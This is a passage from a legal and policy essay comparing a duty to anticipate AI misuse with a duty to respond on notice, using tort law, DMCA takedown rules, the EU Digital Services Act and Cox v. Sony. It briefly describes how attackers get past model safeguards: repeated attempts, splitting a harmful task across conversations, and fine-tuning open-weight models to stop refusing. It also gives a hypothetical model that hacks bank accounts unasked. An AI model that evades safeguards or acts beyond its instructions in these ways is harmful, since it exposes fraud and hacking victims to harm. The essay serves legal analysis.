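# Must AI developers anticipate misuse of their models, or only respond when it is reported?

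## Misuse of AI models and the two ways of assigning responsibility for it

General-purpose AI models write text and computer code, generate images, audio and video, and carry out tasks on a computer. Most people use them for ordinary work, but some use them to defraud strangers, make sexual images of people they know, break into computer systems or seek help building weapons. Authorities can punish those users if they can find them. It is harder to decide whether the law should also hold the model's developer responsible. It could do so in broadly two ways, by requiring the developer to look for foreseeable misuse and take precautions before anyone is harmed, or by requiring it to act only once it learns of a particular misuse.

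### Frontier developers and their models

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples. Such a model consists of an enormous array of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a typed question into an output such as an answer. A training process adjusts these numbers, rather than engineers choosing them by hand. The process starts with much of the text on the internet, and further rounds sharpen particular skills.

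The developer therefore has no simple way to tell what its model can do, and some abilities come to light only after release, when users find better ways to draw them out. The range of uses is also open-ended. A company whose program only diagnoses diseases can anticipate most of the ways someone might abuse it, but Ramakrishnan argues that this is far harder for a general-purpose model.

A statute needs a more precise threshold than "most capable", and California set one in September 2025 with a law commonly known as SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Many of the heavier obligations apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue,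 combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year.

### Misuse, from one victim to thousands

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to do something harmful or unlawful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes it from malfunction, in which the model fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give a hypothetical example of each. A model malfunctions if a user tells it to make money and it hacks into bank accounts unasked. A criminal who gets a model to help build a computer worm is misusing it.

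Some misuse has a single victim. For example, a pupil might give an image generator a photograph of a classmate, ask for a sexual picture of them and pass it round the school. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The victim often finds out and can complain.

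A fraud campaign reaches more people and leaves less evidence. Scammers clone the voice of a relative or chief executive, or write in that person's name. In documented cases, executives have authorised transfers of millions, and ordinary people have sent smaller sums to someone posing as a person they loved. Many victims are too embarrassed to report what happened. Others cannot report the role of AI because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a person whose bank login has been stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved.

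People might also use a model to help make a weapon that could kill thousands. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI wrote in February of that year that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026, as Ramakrishnan records, it reported that one model had reached that point. There is no public record of a successful attack of this kind, but a developer that waited for a victim's complaint would receive it only after an attack.

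### What a developer can do before and after release

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. The developer has the widest choice of safeguards before release. It can test whether the model gives real help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, then test it with tricks users are likely to try and train against those too. It can leave material out of the training data. Filtering out sexual content, for instance, makes it harder to create intimate images of real people. The developer can also limit who gets the model. In 2026, Anthropic gave a model with exceptional hacking ability first to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before a wider release.

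The developer's options afterwards depend on how the model is released. Users reach a closed model only through the developer's own website or programming interface, so the developer can log requests, filter answers, flag odd patterns of use, demand proof of age or identity, suspend accounts and update the model. Suspension sometimes works very well. For example, security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs to generate code that antivirus software will miss, and the provider can disrupt it by closing the attacker's account.

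These safeguards do not stop all misuse. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. A patient user can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. After releasing one, the developer can do almost nothing about misuse because it cannot see requests, control accounts or recall copies, and a user with modest technical skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Companies still have good reasons to publish weights, since outside researchers can study the model's inner workings and smaller firms can build on it. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones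 in late 2025, so an ability that one company carefully restricts may be available without safeguards fairly soon.

### Liability after harm and regulation before it

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, the law that applies by default to careless harm is negligence. It belongs to the law of torts, the civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of the US Congress, sets out what the plaintiff must ordinarily prove:

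- **Duty:** the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, typically to take reasonable care.
- **Breach:** the defendant fell short of it.
- **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind that the law recognises.
- **Causation:** the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the connection between them is direct enough. A defendant does not usually answer for injuries that it could not reasonably have anticipated.

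The computer worm example shows how these elements apply. In van der Merwe and colleagues' version, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal has used it to build a worm that does millions of dollars of damage to property. The owners of that property can make a good case that the company owed them a duty of care, because it owes one to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. To decide whether the company breached that duty, a court would look at what other developers do, because failing to follow the industry's safety practices is strong evidence of carelessness. The law plainly recognises property damage as an injury. Causation holds because van der Merwe and colleagues stipulate that the criminal could not have built or used the worm without the model, or with a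 properly safeguarded one. A real defendant would dispute this by pointing to the other models available to the criminal.

Someone physically injured by a weapon has a much more conventional negligence claim than someone whose harm is only financial or emotional. The Congressional Research Service notes that American courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, and Ramakrishnan adds that the duty to avoid causing emotional injury exists only in narrow circumstances. A pensioner who has paid an impostor, or a pupil whose classmate has made a sexual image of her, may therefore get little from ordinary negligence law, however careless the developer was.

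Regulation sets a rule in advance, and officials can enforce it before anyone is harmed. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A sexual image of a classmate falls far below this threshold, as does nearly all fraud.

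Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. A company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters, and a judgment may take years. They want liability as well, because a court can judge each case on its facts when the technology has changed faster than the rules, and because many courts are harder to lobby than one agency. The two also reinforce each other, since courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

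Whether to use regulation or liability is a separate question from whether developers must anticipate misuse or only respond to it, though the two are easy to confuse. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but the jury may have to decide what the company should have done beforehand. A regulator can also write a rule that requires nothing of a company until a complaint comes in.

### Answering for another person's wrong

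When a model is misused, someone other than the developer does the wrong, usually on purpose. Courts have long been wary of holding one party liable for another's wrongdoing. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment on section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American tort law, which uses the example of shops that sell cars and guns. A seller can foresee, in a general way, that some buyers will drive irresponsibly or use a gun for a crime. But sending every resulting claim to a jury would be troublesome, so judges first consider whether public policy supports a duty at all. They have held, for example, that a car dealer has no duty to find out whether a customer has a valid driving licence.

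The same instinct applies to AI models. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into and empty a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay merely for releasing a good teacher. His reason is that honest pupils, and the people who benefit from their work, gain far more than the developer earns from them. A developer that had to pay for the harm from every crime would have an incentive to make the model refuse lessons that benefit almost everyone.

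That is an argument against liability without fault, but it does not show that developers should never be liable. Some in the industry appear to think they never should be. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who has argued that liability should attach to particular applications of a technology and not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan finds a complete exemption indefensible in law and in principle, but he leaves open how far liability for misuse should go.

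Existing doctrine does not settle whether developers must anticipate misuse. Courts now tend to treat a third party's misuse as an "intervening cause", which breaks the causal link between the defendant's carelessness and the injury, only where the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers have publicly warned about misuse, so it is hard for them to call it unforeseeable. But courts interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly depending on what they consider fair, and American states have already reached different conclusions about the liability of gun manufacturers for mass shootings. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states may divide similarly over AI.

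### The two duties in their pure forms

A duty to respond begins only when the developer has notice, meaning information that the law treats as giving it knowledge of a particular misuse, output or user. Until then, the developer need not search for misuse and is not at fault for not knowing about it. A duty to anticipate begins before notice and requires the developer to look for foreseeable misuse and take reasonable precautions against it. The developer can therefore be at fault even if no one ever reports misuse.

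Suppose a company releases a chatbot, a closed model, on 1 March. On 10 April a gang opens an account and has the chatbot write hundreds of messages in which a grandchild, supposedly stranded abroad, begs for money. The first victim pays on 14 April. On 2 May the police, who have seized a gang member's laptop, send the company the account name.

The duty to respond begins on 2 May. The company must look into the account and, if the police are right, close it within a reasonable time. If it delays, it may be responsible for what later victims lose, but not for what victims paid between 14 April and 2 May. If the gang opened a second account on 9 May, the strictest version of the duty would not apply to it until somebody reported it too.

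The duty to anticipate begins before 1 March, while the company is preparing the release. Impersonation fraud is a well-known class of misuse, so the company must find out how readily the chatbot writes fraudulent messages of this kind and take reasonable steps, which might include trained refusals, limits on new accounts and some monitoring. If it did none of this, it was already in breach on the day of release, and the victim of 14 April can rely on that breach, though whether that victim recovers anything still depends on the rule about financial loss. If it took reasonable precautions and the gang got past them, there was no breach, because the duty to anticipate does not require a guarantee against misuse. Only strict liability would come close to such a guarantee, because it makes a defendant pay however careful it was.

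If the company's automatic filter had flagged the account on 20 April but no employee had looked at the alert, the duty to respond would begin on either 20 April or 2 May, depending on what kind of knowledge the law counts as notice. If the gang had instead downloaded an open-weight model, there would have been no account for the police to name or the company to close.

Real rules fall between the two forms. They differ in which classes of misuse a company must look for, how hard it must look, and what it must do when it finds or hears of misuse. Negligence law requires a company to guard only against what a reasonable company would have expected, and a complaint can raise that standard from the day it arrives. SB 53 includes parts of both duties. A large frontier developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it deploys a new frontier model, and a frontier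 developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

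## Duties that begin with notice

Duties that begin with notice are much older than the internet. Under the common law's "one-bite" rule, a dog's owner pays for an attack if the owner already knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was dangerous. Despite the rule's name, the dog need not have bitten anyone before. If it has lunged at the postman, the owner has had a warning, and the first person it bites can recover damages. The warning must also match the injury, so an owner who knows that a dog kills chickens does not necessarily know that it will attack a child.

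Because most dogs never hurt anyone, the rule doesn't presume that a dog is dangerous until that particular dog has shown that it is, whereas the law presumes that a tiger is dangerous from the start. Once the owner knows that a dog is dangerous, the owner must pay for its next attack, even if the garden was well fenced. Many American states now make owners pay for the first bite too, whatever they knew.

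Under this rule, almost any form of warning is enough, whether a neighbour complains or the owner sees the problem firsthand. Rules for companies with millions of customers have to be more exact. They must specify who may give notice, what it must contain, what the company must then do and how quickly, and what counts as the company knowing something.

### What counts as knowing

Actual knowledge is what a person in fact knew. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as having known, and American tort law has a weaker and a stronger version of it. Under the weaker version, a person has "reason to know" a fact if information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it. Under the stronger, a person "should know" a fact if a reasonable person would have gone and found it out. An owner who comes home to find the postman injured and a torn piece of his uniform in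 the dog's basket has reason to know that the dog bites. An owner who adopted the dog yesterday and never asked about its past has no such information, so only the "should know" standard would treat them as knowing. A "reason to know" rule still depends on notice, but a "should know" rule includes a duty to look, and to that extent it is already a duty to anticipate.

The doctrine of wilful blindness applies to people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the rival's patent. Under the Court's test, as described in Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the defendant must believe it highly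 probable that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough. A company is therefore not wilfully blind merely because it never searches for wrongdoing, but it might be if it told its staff to stop opening complaints.

Knowledge can also be more or less specific. An internet provider may know that some of its customers pirate music, that someone using one household's connection does, or that the teenager in that household copied a certain song last Tuesday. Most of the recent litigation is about how specific a company's knowledge must be before it has to act.

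### Copyright notice and takedown

The best-known notice rule is section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. It is a safe harbour, which frees a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, it covers four types of online service, three of which must follow a notice-and-takedown procedure to qualify. The fourth only carries data from one place to another, so it has nothing to take down.

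For a site that stores its users' uploads, the official text of the section on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, lays down this sequence:

1. The site designates an agent to receive complaints, and adopts a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".
2. A copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, sends the agent a signed notice. It identifies the work and the unauthorised copy, gives enough detail to find that copy, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
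3. The site removes the copy or blocks access to it "expeditiously". The statute sets no number of hours or days.
4. The site tells the user, who can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
5. The site restores the material 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice, unless the complainant has gone to court in the meantime.

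The complainant also faces a penalty for perjury, but only for falsely claiming to act for the copyright owner, not for being wrong about whether the upload infringed. Section 512(f) separately allows suits against people who knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing.

A site can lose its protection without receiving notice if it actually knows that particular material infringes or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent ("red flag" knowledge). In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York held that both kinds of knowledge must be about particular items. Actual knowledge depends on what the site's staff believed, and red-flag knowledge on what would have been obvious to a reasonable person with the same facts. Estimates that 75–80% of YouTube's streams contained copyrighted material did not, by themselves, show that the company knew of any particular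 infringing clip.

The site need not search for such clips either. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the statute as a "grand bargain", in which service providers cooperate with copyright owners in return for protection from most liability, and notes that the DMCA expressly does not require them to monitor. Only the repeat-infringer policy goes beyond individual items. It requires a provider to keep count of the complaints about an account, and enough of them become a reason to prevent future uploads. This is close to the dog owner's position, except that it usually takes several incidents, not one, before the provider must act.

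### The European rule for illegal content of every kind

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) pairs a safe harbour, in Article 6, with a separate duty to handle complaints. Under Article 6, a company that stores content for its users is not liable for that content if it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal and, where someone claims damages, no awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has either, it must act promptly. The wording resembles that of section 512, but Article 6 covers all illegal content, including defamation, counterfeit goods and terrorist propaganda.

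Article 8 prohibits any general obligation on these companies to monitor what they store or look for signs of illegal activity. Section 512, the American provision, only lets a provider keep its safe harbour without monitoring, whereas Article 8 also prevents national governments from imposing a general monitoring duty by other means.

Article 16 requires every hosting company to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. According to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms*, any individual or organisation may use it, not only the victim. The person reporting must explain why the content is illegal, say exactly where it is, and state that they genuinely believe the report is accurate. They normally give a name and email address, but reports of child sexual abuse can be anonymous.

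According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a notice gives a company actual knowledge of an item only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A report of a video of child abuse would clearly meet this test. A restaurateur's complaint that a review falsely mentions a cockroach in the soup might not, because the company can't tell from the review whether the claim is true. The company must still decide what to do about the review in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" way. *How to Apply the Notice and Action Requirements* lists questions that this phrase leaves open, including whether a diligent company must enforce its own rules or only the law, and whether a message sent outside the official reporting channel counts. The largest platforms also have a separate obligation to assess certain risks in advance.

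### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The American Take It Down Act is narrower and much stricter about time. It covers intimate images, real or computer-generated, published without the consent of the person they show. A platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The commission, a consumer protection agency, began enforcing the Act's removal rules on 19 May 2026.

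If the pupil who made a fake sexual picture of a classmate posts it on a social network, the classmate, or someone authorised to act for her, can ask the network to take it down. According to *Reminder*, a compliance note from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association, the request must include a signature, the identity of the image, a good-faith statement that she did not consent to its publication, and contact details. The network then has two days to remove it. If the pupil makes a second picture the following week, the classmate must send another request, because the new picture is not an identical copy. She cannot use the TAKE IT DOWN Act against the companies that carried the picture by broadband or email, because *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that the Act's definition of a platform excludes both services.

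The incentives all favour removal. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* reports that a platform that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. A platform that follows the process and removes something lawful is protected from liability for doing so, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. Unlike section 512, the Act gives the person who posted the image no counter-notice procedure. That is a reasonable choice for genuine victims, since every hour an image stays online can mean more copies, but it also makes the Act attractive to anyone who wants a lawful picture removed.

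### Harassment that a school knows about

American schools have a notice duty that concerns people rather than content. Title IX, a 1972 law, bars sex discrimination in federally funded education, and the Supreme Court has treated sexual harassment as a form of it. In *Gebser v. Lago Vista* (1998), a pupil sued her school district over a teacher's sexual relationship with her. Other parents had already complained to the principal about the teacher's suggestive remarks in class. The Court held, five to four, that these complaints were not enough, because the district would owe damages only if an official with the power to correct the misconduct actually knew of it and responded with "deliberate indifference".

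The Court extended the rule to harassment by other pupils a year later, in *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education*. A ten-year-old girl and her mother had complained for months about a boy in her class, and for most of that time the school would not let her change seats. The Court again split five to four, this time in the girl's favour, and held that a school can be liable if it has substantial control over the harasser and the setting, and if the harassment is so severe and pervasive that it denies the victim equal access to education. The school's response must also be clearly unreasonable given what it knew. The school need not stop the harassment or expel anyone, and the standard is more forgiving than "expeditiously" or "within 48 hours".

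*Gebser* also raises the question of whose knowledge counts. If a complaint reaches only a classroom assistant, the district may never be treated as knowing about it. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that school boards could escape liability by insulating themselves from such information. Any notice rule that counts only actual knowledge gives an organisation a reason to delay passing bad news to the people whose knowledge counts. The doctrines of constructive knowledge and wilful blindness reduce this incentive but do not remove it.

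### How often notices lead to wrongful removal

A notice is an accusation that the company usually has to act on before any court has examined it. The company may owe damages or a penalty if it leaves unlawful material up, but it normally loses just one upload among millions if it takes down something lawful.

In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how hosting companies respond to complaints. It posted a text by the nineteenth-century author Multatuli, long out of copyright, with ten Dutch providers. It then sent each a confidently worded complaint from a free email account, in the name of an invented society of copyright holders. Seven removed the text. The test was small and took place under the older European law on which Article 6 is based.

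The largest body of evidence comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them automated requests for Google to drop search results. In 4.2% of the sample, the material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which suggests about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Features that raised doubts about a request's validity appeared in 28.4%. These figures describe requests rather than removals, since Google refuses some, and a doubtful request is not necessarily wrong.

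Few people contest a removal. YouTube reported that its automatic matching system, which goes well beyond what section 512 requires, generated about 722 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of these claims and won roughly 2.2 million disputes, or 60%. It is unclear from these figures whether mistakes are rare or most people affected by one do nothing about it.

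Penalties for false notices do little to correct this. The law professor Eric Goldman said at a roundtable that he had found only about 25 cases under section 512(f) since 2017, and that courts had analysed the substance in fewer than half of them (recorded in Tushnet, 2019, *SESSION 3*). The damage from a false notice can also extend beyond the item it names. The shopping platform Shopify gives merchants a "strike" for each notice and closes their shops after enough strikes. According to Techdirt, Shopify complained in a lawsuit that unscrupulous people were using this system to attack competitors. Merchants can remove a strike with a counter-notice, but a sudden wave of notices may close the shop of a merchant who doesn't know about the procedure.

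### Section 230, under which notice changes nothing

An American court rejected notice liability for most other kinds of content because it feared that services would remove too much. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, an online service is not to be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It was unclear at first whether this protected a service that knew the information was false. Defamation law already distinguished publishers from distributors such as bookshops, which became liable only once they knew or had reason to know what a book contained.

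In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim against America Online (AOL) over a user's posts, even though AOL had notice of them. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an anonymous user posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the dead, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts. Zeran was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes, including death threats. He told AOL, which removed the first advertisement, but more appeared, and he sued AOL for acting too slowly.

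The court gave two main reasons. If notice created liability, a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly or remove the material to be safe, and anyone who disliked a statement could exploit this by complaining. A service that monitored its own boards would also learn more, and so face more liability, than one that did not. Evidence on copyright takedowns supports the first reason well. The second applies wherever liability depends on knowledge, though lawmakers can address it more narrowly. Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, for instance, provides that a company does not lose its liability exemption merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content.

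The drawback of the American solution is that a person in Zeran's position has no claim against the service, however clear the complaint. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* contrasts this immunity with the European knowledge standard and notes that the immunity has exceptions for federal crimes, certain intellectual property claims and sex trafficking. Copyright claims are among these exceptions, so section 512 still applies to them.

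### Knowing in general that customers commit crimes

Even where no immunity applies, a victim needs a legal theory that makes the company liable for its customer's wrongdoing. One such theory is aiding and abetting. The Supreme Court has recently considered twice whether a company aids a crime by doing business when it knows some of its customers are criminals.

In January 2017 a gunman acting for Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that allows claims against those who knowingly give terrorists substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group recruited and raised money on their services, and had removed too little of its content. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiders and abettors must consciously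 and culpably take part in a wrong to help it succeed. The companies had given Islamic State the same service as everyone else, and the relatives could not connect that service to the attack. The relatives had also identified no independent legal duty to remove terrorists, so failing to remove them could hardly count as assistance.

Mexico made a somewhat more specific allegation against American gun manufacturers. It said they kept selling through the same channels even though they knew that certain dealers supplied the cartels. A federal statute shields manufacturers from most suits over criminal use of their guns, unless they knowingly broke certain laws. Mexico argued that they had done so by aiding illegal sales. The Court again disagreed unanimously, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, who supplied honest and dishonest dealers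 alike, and Mexico had not alleged that the manufacturers treated the dishonest dealers differently. It also had not tied the manufacturers to particular illegal sales.

Both decisions concern participation in someone else's wrong rather than carelessness. They mean that an ordinary seller does not become an accomplice just by having general knowledge about its customers, even if that knowledge is accurate and long-standing. Other law may still require a company to act on what it knows.

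### Cox v. Sony and notice of a particular account

Cox Communications, which sells internet access to about six million subscribers, had much more specific information. Sony and other music companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to detect people sharing their songs. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying the internet address of a subscriber's connection, according to the Supreme Court's opinion as published by FindLaw.

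Cox sent a warning after the second notice about an account, suspended the connection after further notices, and considered ending the service after 13. Cox said this system stopped 98% of the infringement identified. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A court had already ruled that Cox could not use the section 512 safe harbour for those years. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that this was because Cox lacked a reasonable policy for terminating repeat infringers.

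The music companies relied on contributory infringement, the copyright doctrine that makes one party liable for helping another to infringe. For half a century, lower courts had applied it to anyone who knew of infringing activity and materially contributed to it. In 2019 a jury found against Cox and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding of contributory infringement.

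On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or supplied a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it was not enough to make it liable.

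Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a third route to liability and allowed courts to infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice identified only a connection, which might serve a family, a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, or the thousands of customers of a smaller provider that bought its access from Cox. Under her approach, a company that knew exactly which customer would do what might be liable, whereas under the majority's rule that knowledge alone would not be enough.

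### Duties and safe harbours after Cox

Sony had argued that the majority's reading would make section 512 pointless for companies like Cox, because they would have no liability to be protected from. Justice Thomas replied that the statute creates defences and does not impose liability. That is correct as a reading of the text, and it shows that notice rules that operate in much the same way can differ in whether they impose liability or only provide a defence against it.

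| Rule | Type | What ignoring a valid notice costs |
|---|---|---|
| One-bite rule | Liability that begins with knowledge | The owner pays for the next attack |
| Section 512 | Safe harbour | A defence; liability depends on other copyright law |
| Digital Services Act, Article 6 | Safe harbour | An exemption; liability depends on other law, often national |
| Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Duty | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
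| Take It Down Act | Duty | A civil penalty for each violation |
| Title IX | Duty | Damages, if the response was clearly unreasonable |
| Section 230 | Immunity | Nothing, for the claims it covers |

For years the distinction made little practical difference in American copyright law, because companies assumed that courts would hold them liable if they left the safe harbour. Cox removed much of that threat. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an internet provider could now sell a connection to every infringer who wanted one. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing under such a rule. Another provider, Grande Communications, had faced a $46.8 million verdict over 1,403 recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away* reports that by July the record companies had told the court they would not pursue the merits further.

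Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, told Congress in May that the *Cox* decision had reduced companies' incentives to curb infringement (Complete Music Update, *This may be the "moment" to rewrite copyright law*, 2026). Bercu (2026) responds in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* that the Court did not tell internet providers to ignore infringement. Both can be right, because the Court removed one of the main penalties for refusing to cooperate but did not forbid or discourage cooperation.

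Companies still have some reasons to act on notices. The decision did not change vicarious liability, which applies when a company profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. The company can be liable even if it doesn't know about the infringement. Cox defeated that claim on appeal because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did, but a marketplace that takes a commission on each sale may find that defence harder to make. A record of acting on complaints is also useful evidence that a company did not encourage infringement, and Justice Thomas relied on Cox's warnings and suspensions as such evidence. Trademark law has an older and potentially broader rule, according to Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights*. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a manufacturer is liable if it continues to supply someone it knows,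 or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa expects defendants to ask courts to narrow that rule too.

Lower courts also disagree about how far Cox extends. Six days after the decision, a federal court in California allowed a photographer's claim against Twitter, now X, to proceed. He alleged that the company had ignored more than 100 takedown notices, and the court distinguished the case because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) concludes that refusing to act on concrete notice may still lead to liability. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what Justice Thomas wrote about knowledge and inaction. In November, another judge in the same district took a stricter view in a suit by the clothing brand Stussy against the online retailer Shein, described in Baker Botts' *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications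 Slammed Shut* (2026). He held that failing to stop reported products from reappearing was not by itself a basis for contributory liability, but let the claim continue because Stussy also alleged that Shein had used its sales data to guide suppliers on what to make. These rulings came at an early stage, when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

Congress could restore the penalty. The Congressional Research Service's options include defining contributory infringement in the statute and making some of the DMCA's requirements mandatory. The second option would turn some conditions of a safe harbour into duties like the one in the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image whether or not a court would hold them responsible for it.

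## Duties that rest on foreseeability

Under ordinary negligence law, a company's duties depend partly on what it should have expected, so they can arise before anyone reports a problem. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised a real risk of that kind of harm. The law requires foreseeability because nobody can guard against a danger they have no reason to suspect. Early English law made people pay for the direct consequences of their acts, whether or not they could have foreseen them. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes how English and American courts began to require foreseeability in the nineteenth century, as industry brought new kinds of accident.

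### Foreseeable, conceivable and probable

Almost any misuse is conceivable. A burglar could use a chatbot's onion soup recipe to make soup and distract a night watchman with it, but no court would expect the developer to have planned for that. Harm can also be foreseeable but very unlikely. In the English case of *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman standing in the road. Balls had landed there about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords agreed that the club could have foreseen such an accident, but ruled for the club because the chance was too small for a reasonable person to do anything about it.

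Whether a defendant could foresee a harm is a separate question from whether it had a duty to act. People who say a developer "should have seen it coming" often conflate the two.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Foreseeability comes up at three points in a negligence claim, and different people decide it.

The judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a passenger to drop a package, which turned out to contain fireworks. They exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have expected the guard's act to endanger a person where she stood. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, when deciding how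 far liability extends.

American states still disagree about how foreseeability affects duty. According to Abungu, judges in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, and Oregon's courts in effect presume it. New York's judges look closely at the facts of each case, which gives a defendant a chance to end the claim before a jury hears it.

The jury usually decides whether the defendant breached its duty, considering how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed others to the same dangers, although one will owe far more in damages. In the same way, a jury should judge the release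 of a model by the whole range of harm the developer risked, not only the harm that occurred.

Proximate cause is the part of causation that limits how far liability extends. The jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. Courts can find an injury foreseeable even if it came about in an unusual way. In a New York case from 1938, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court treated the death as foreseeable. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects the same approach to apply to AI, so that a developer need not have foreseen exactly how an injury would happen, as long as it should have foreseen harm of that general kind.

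### Levels of description

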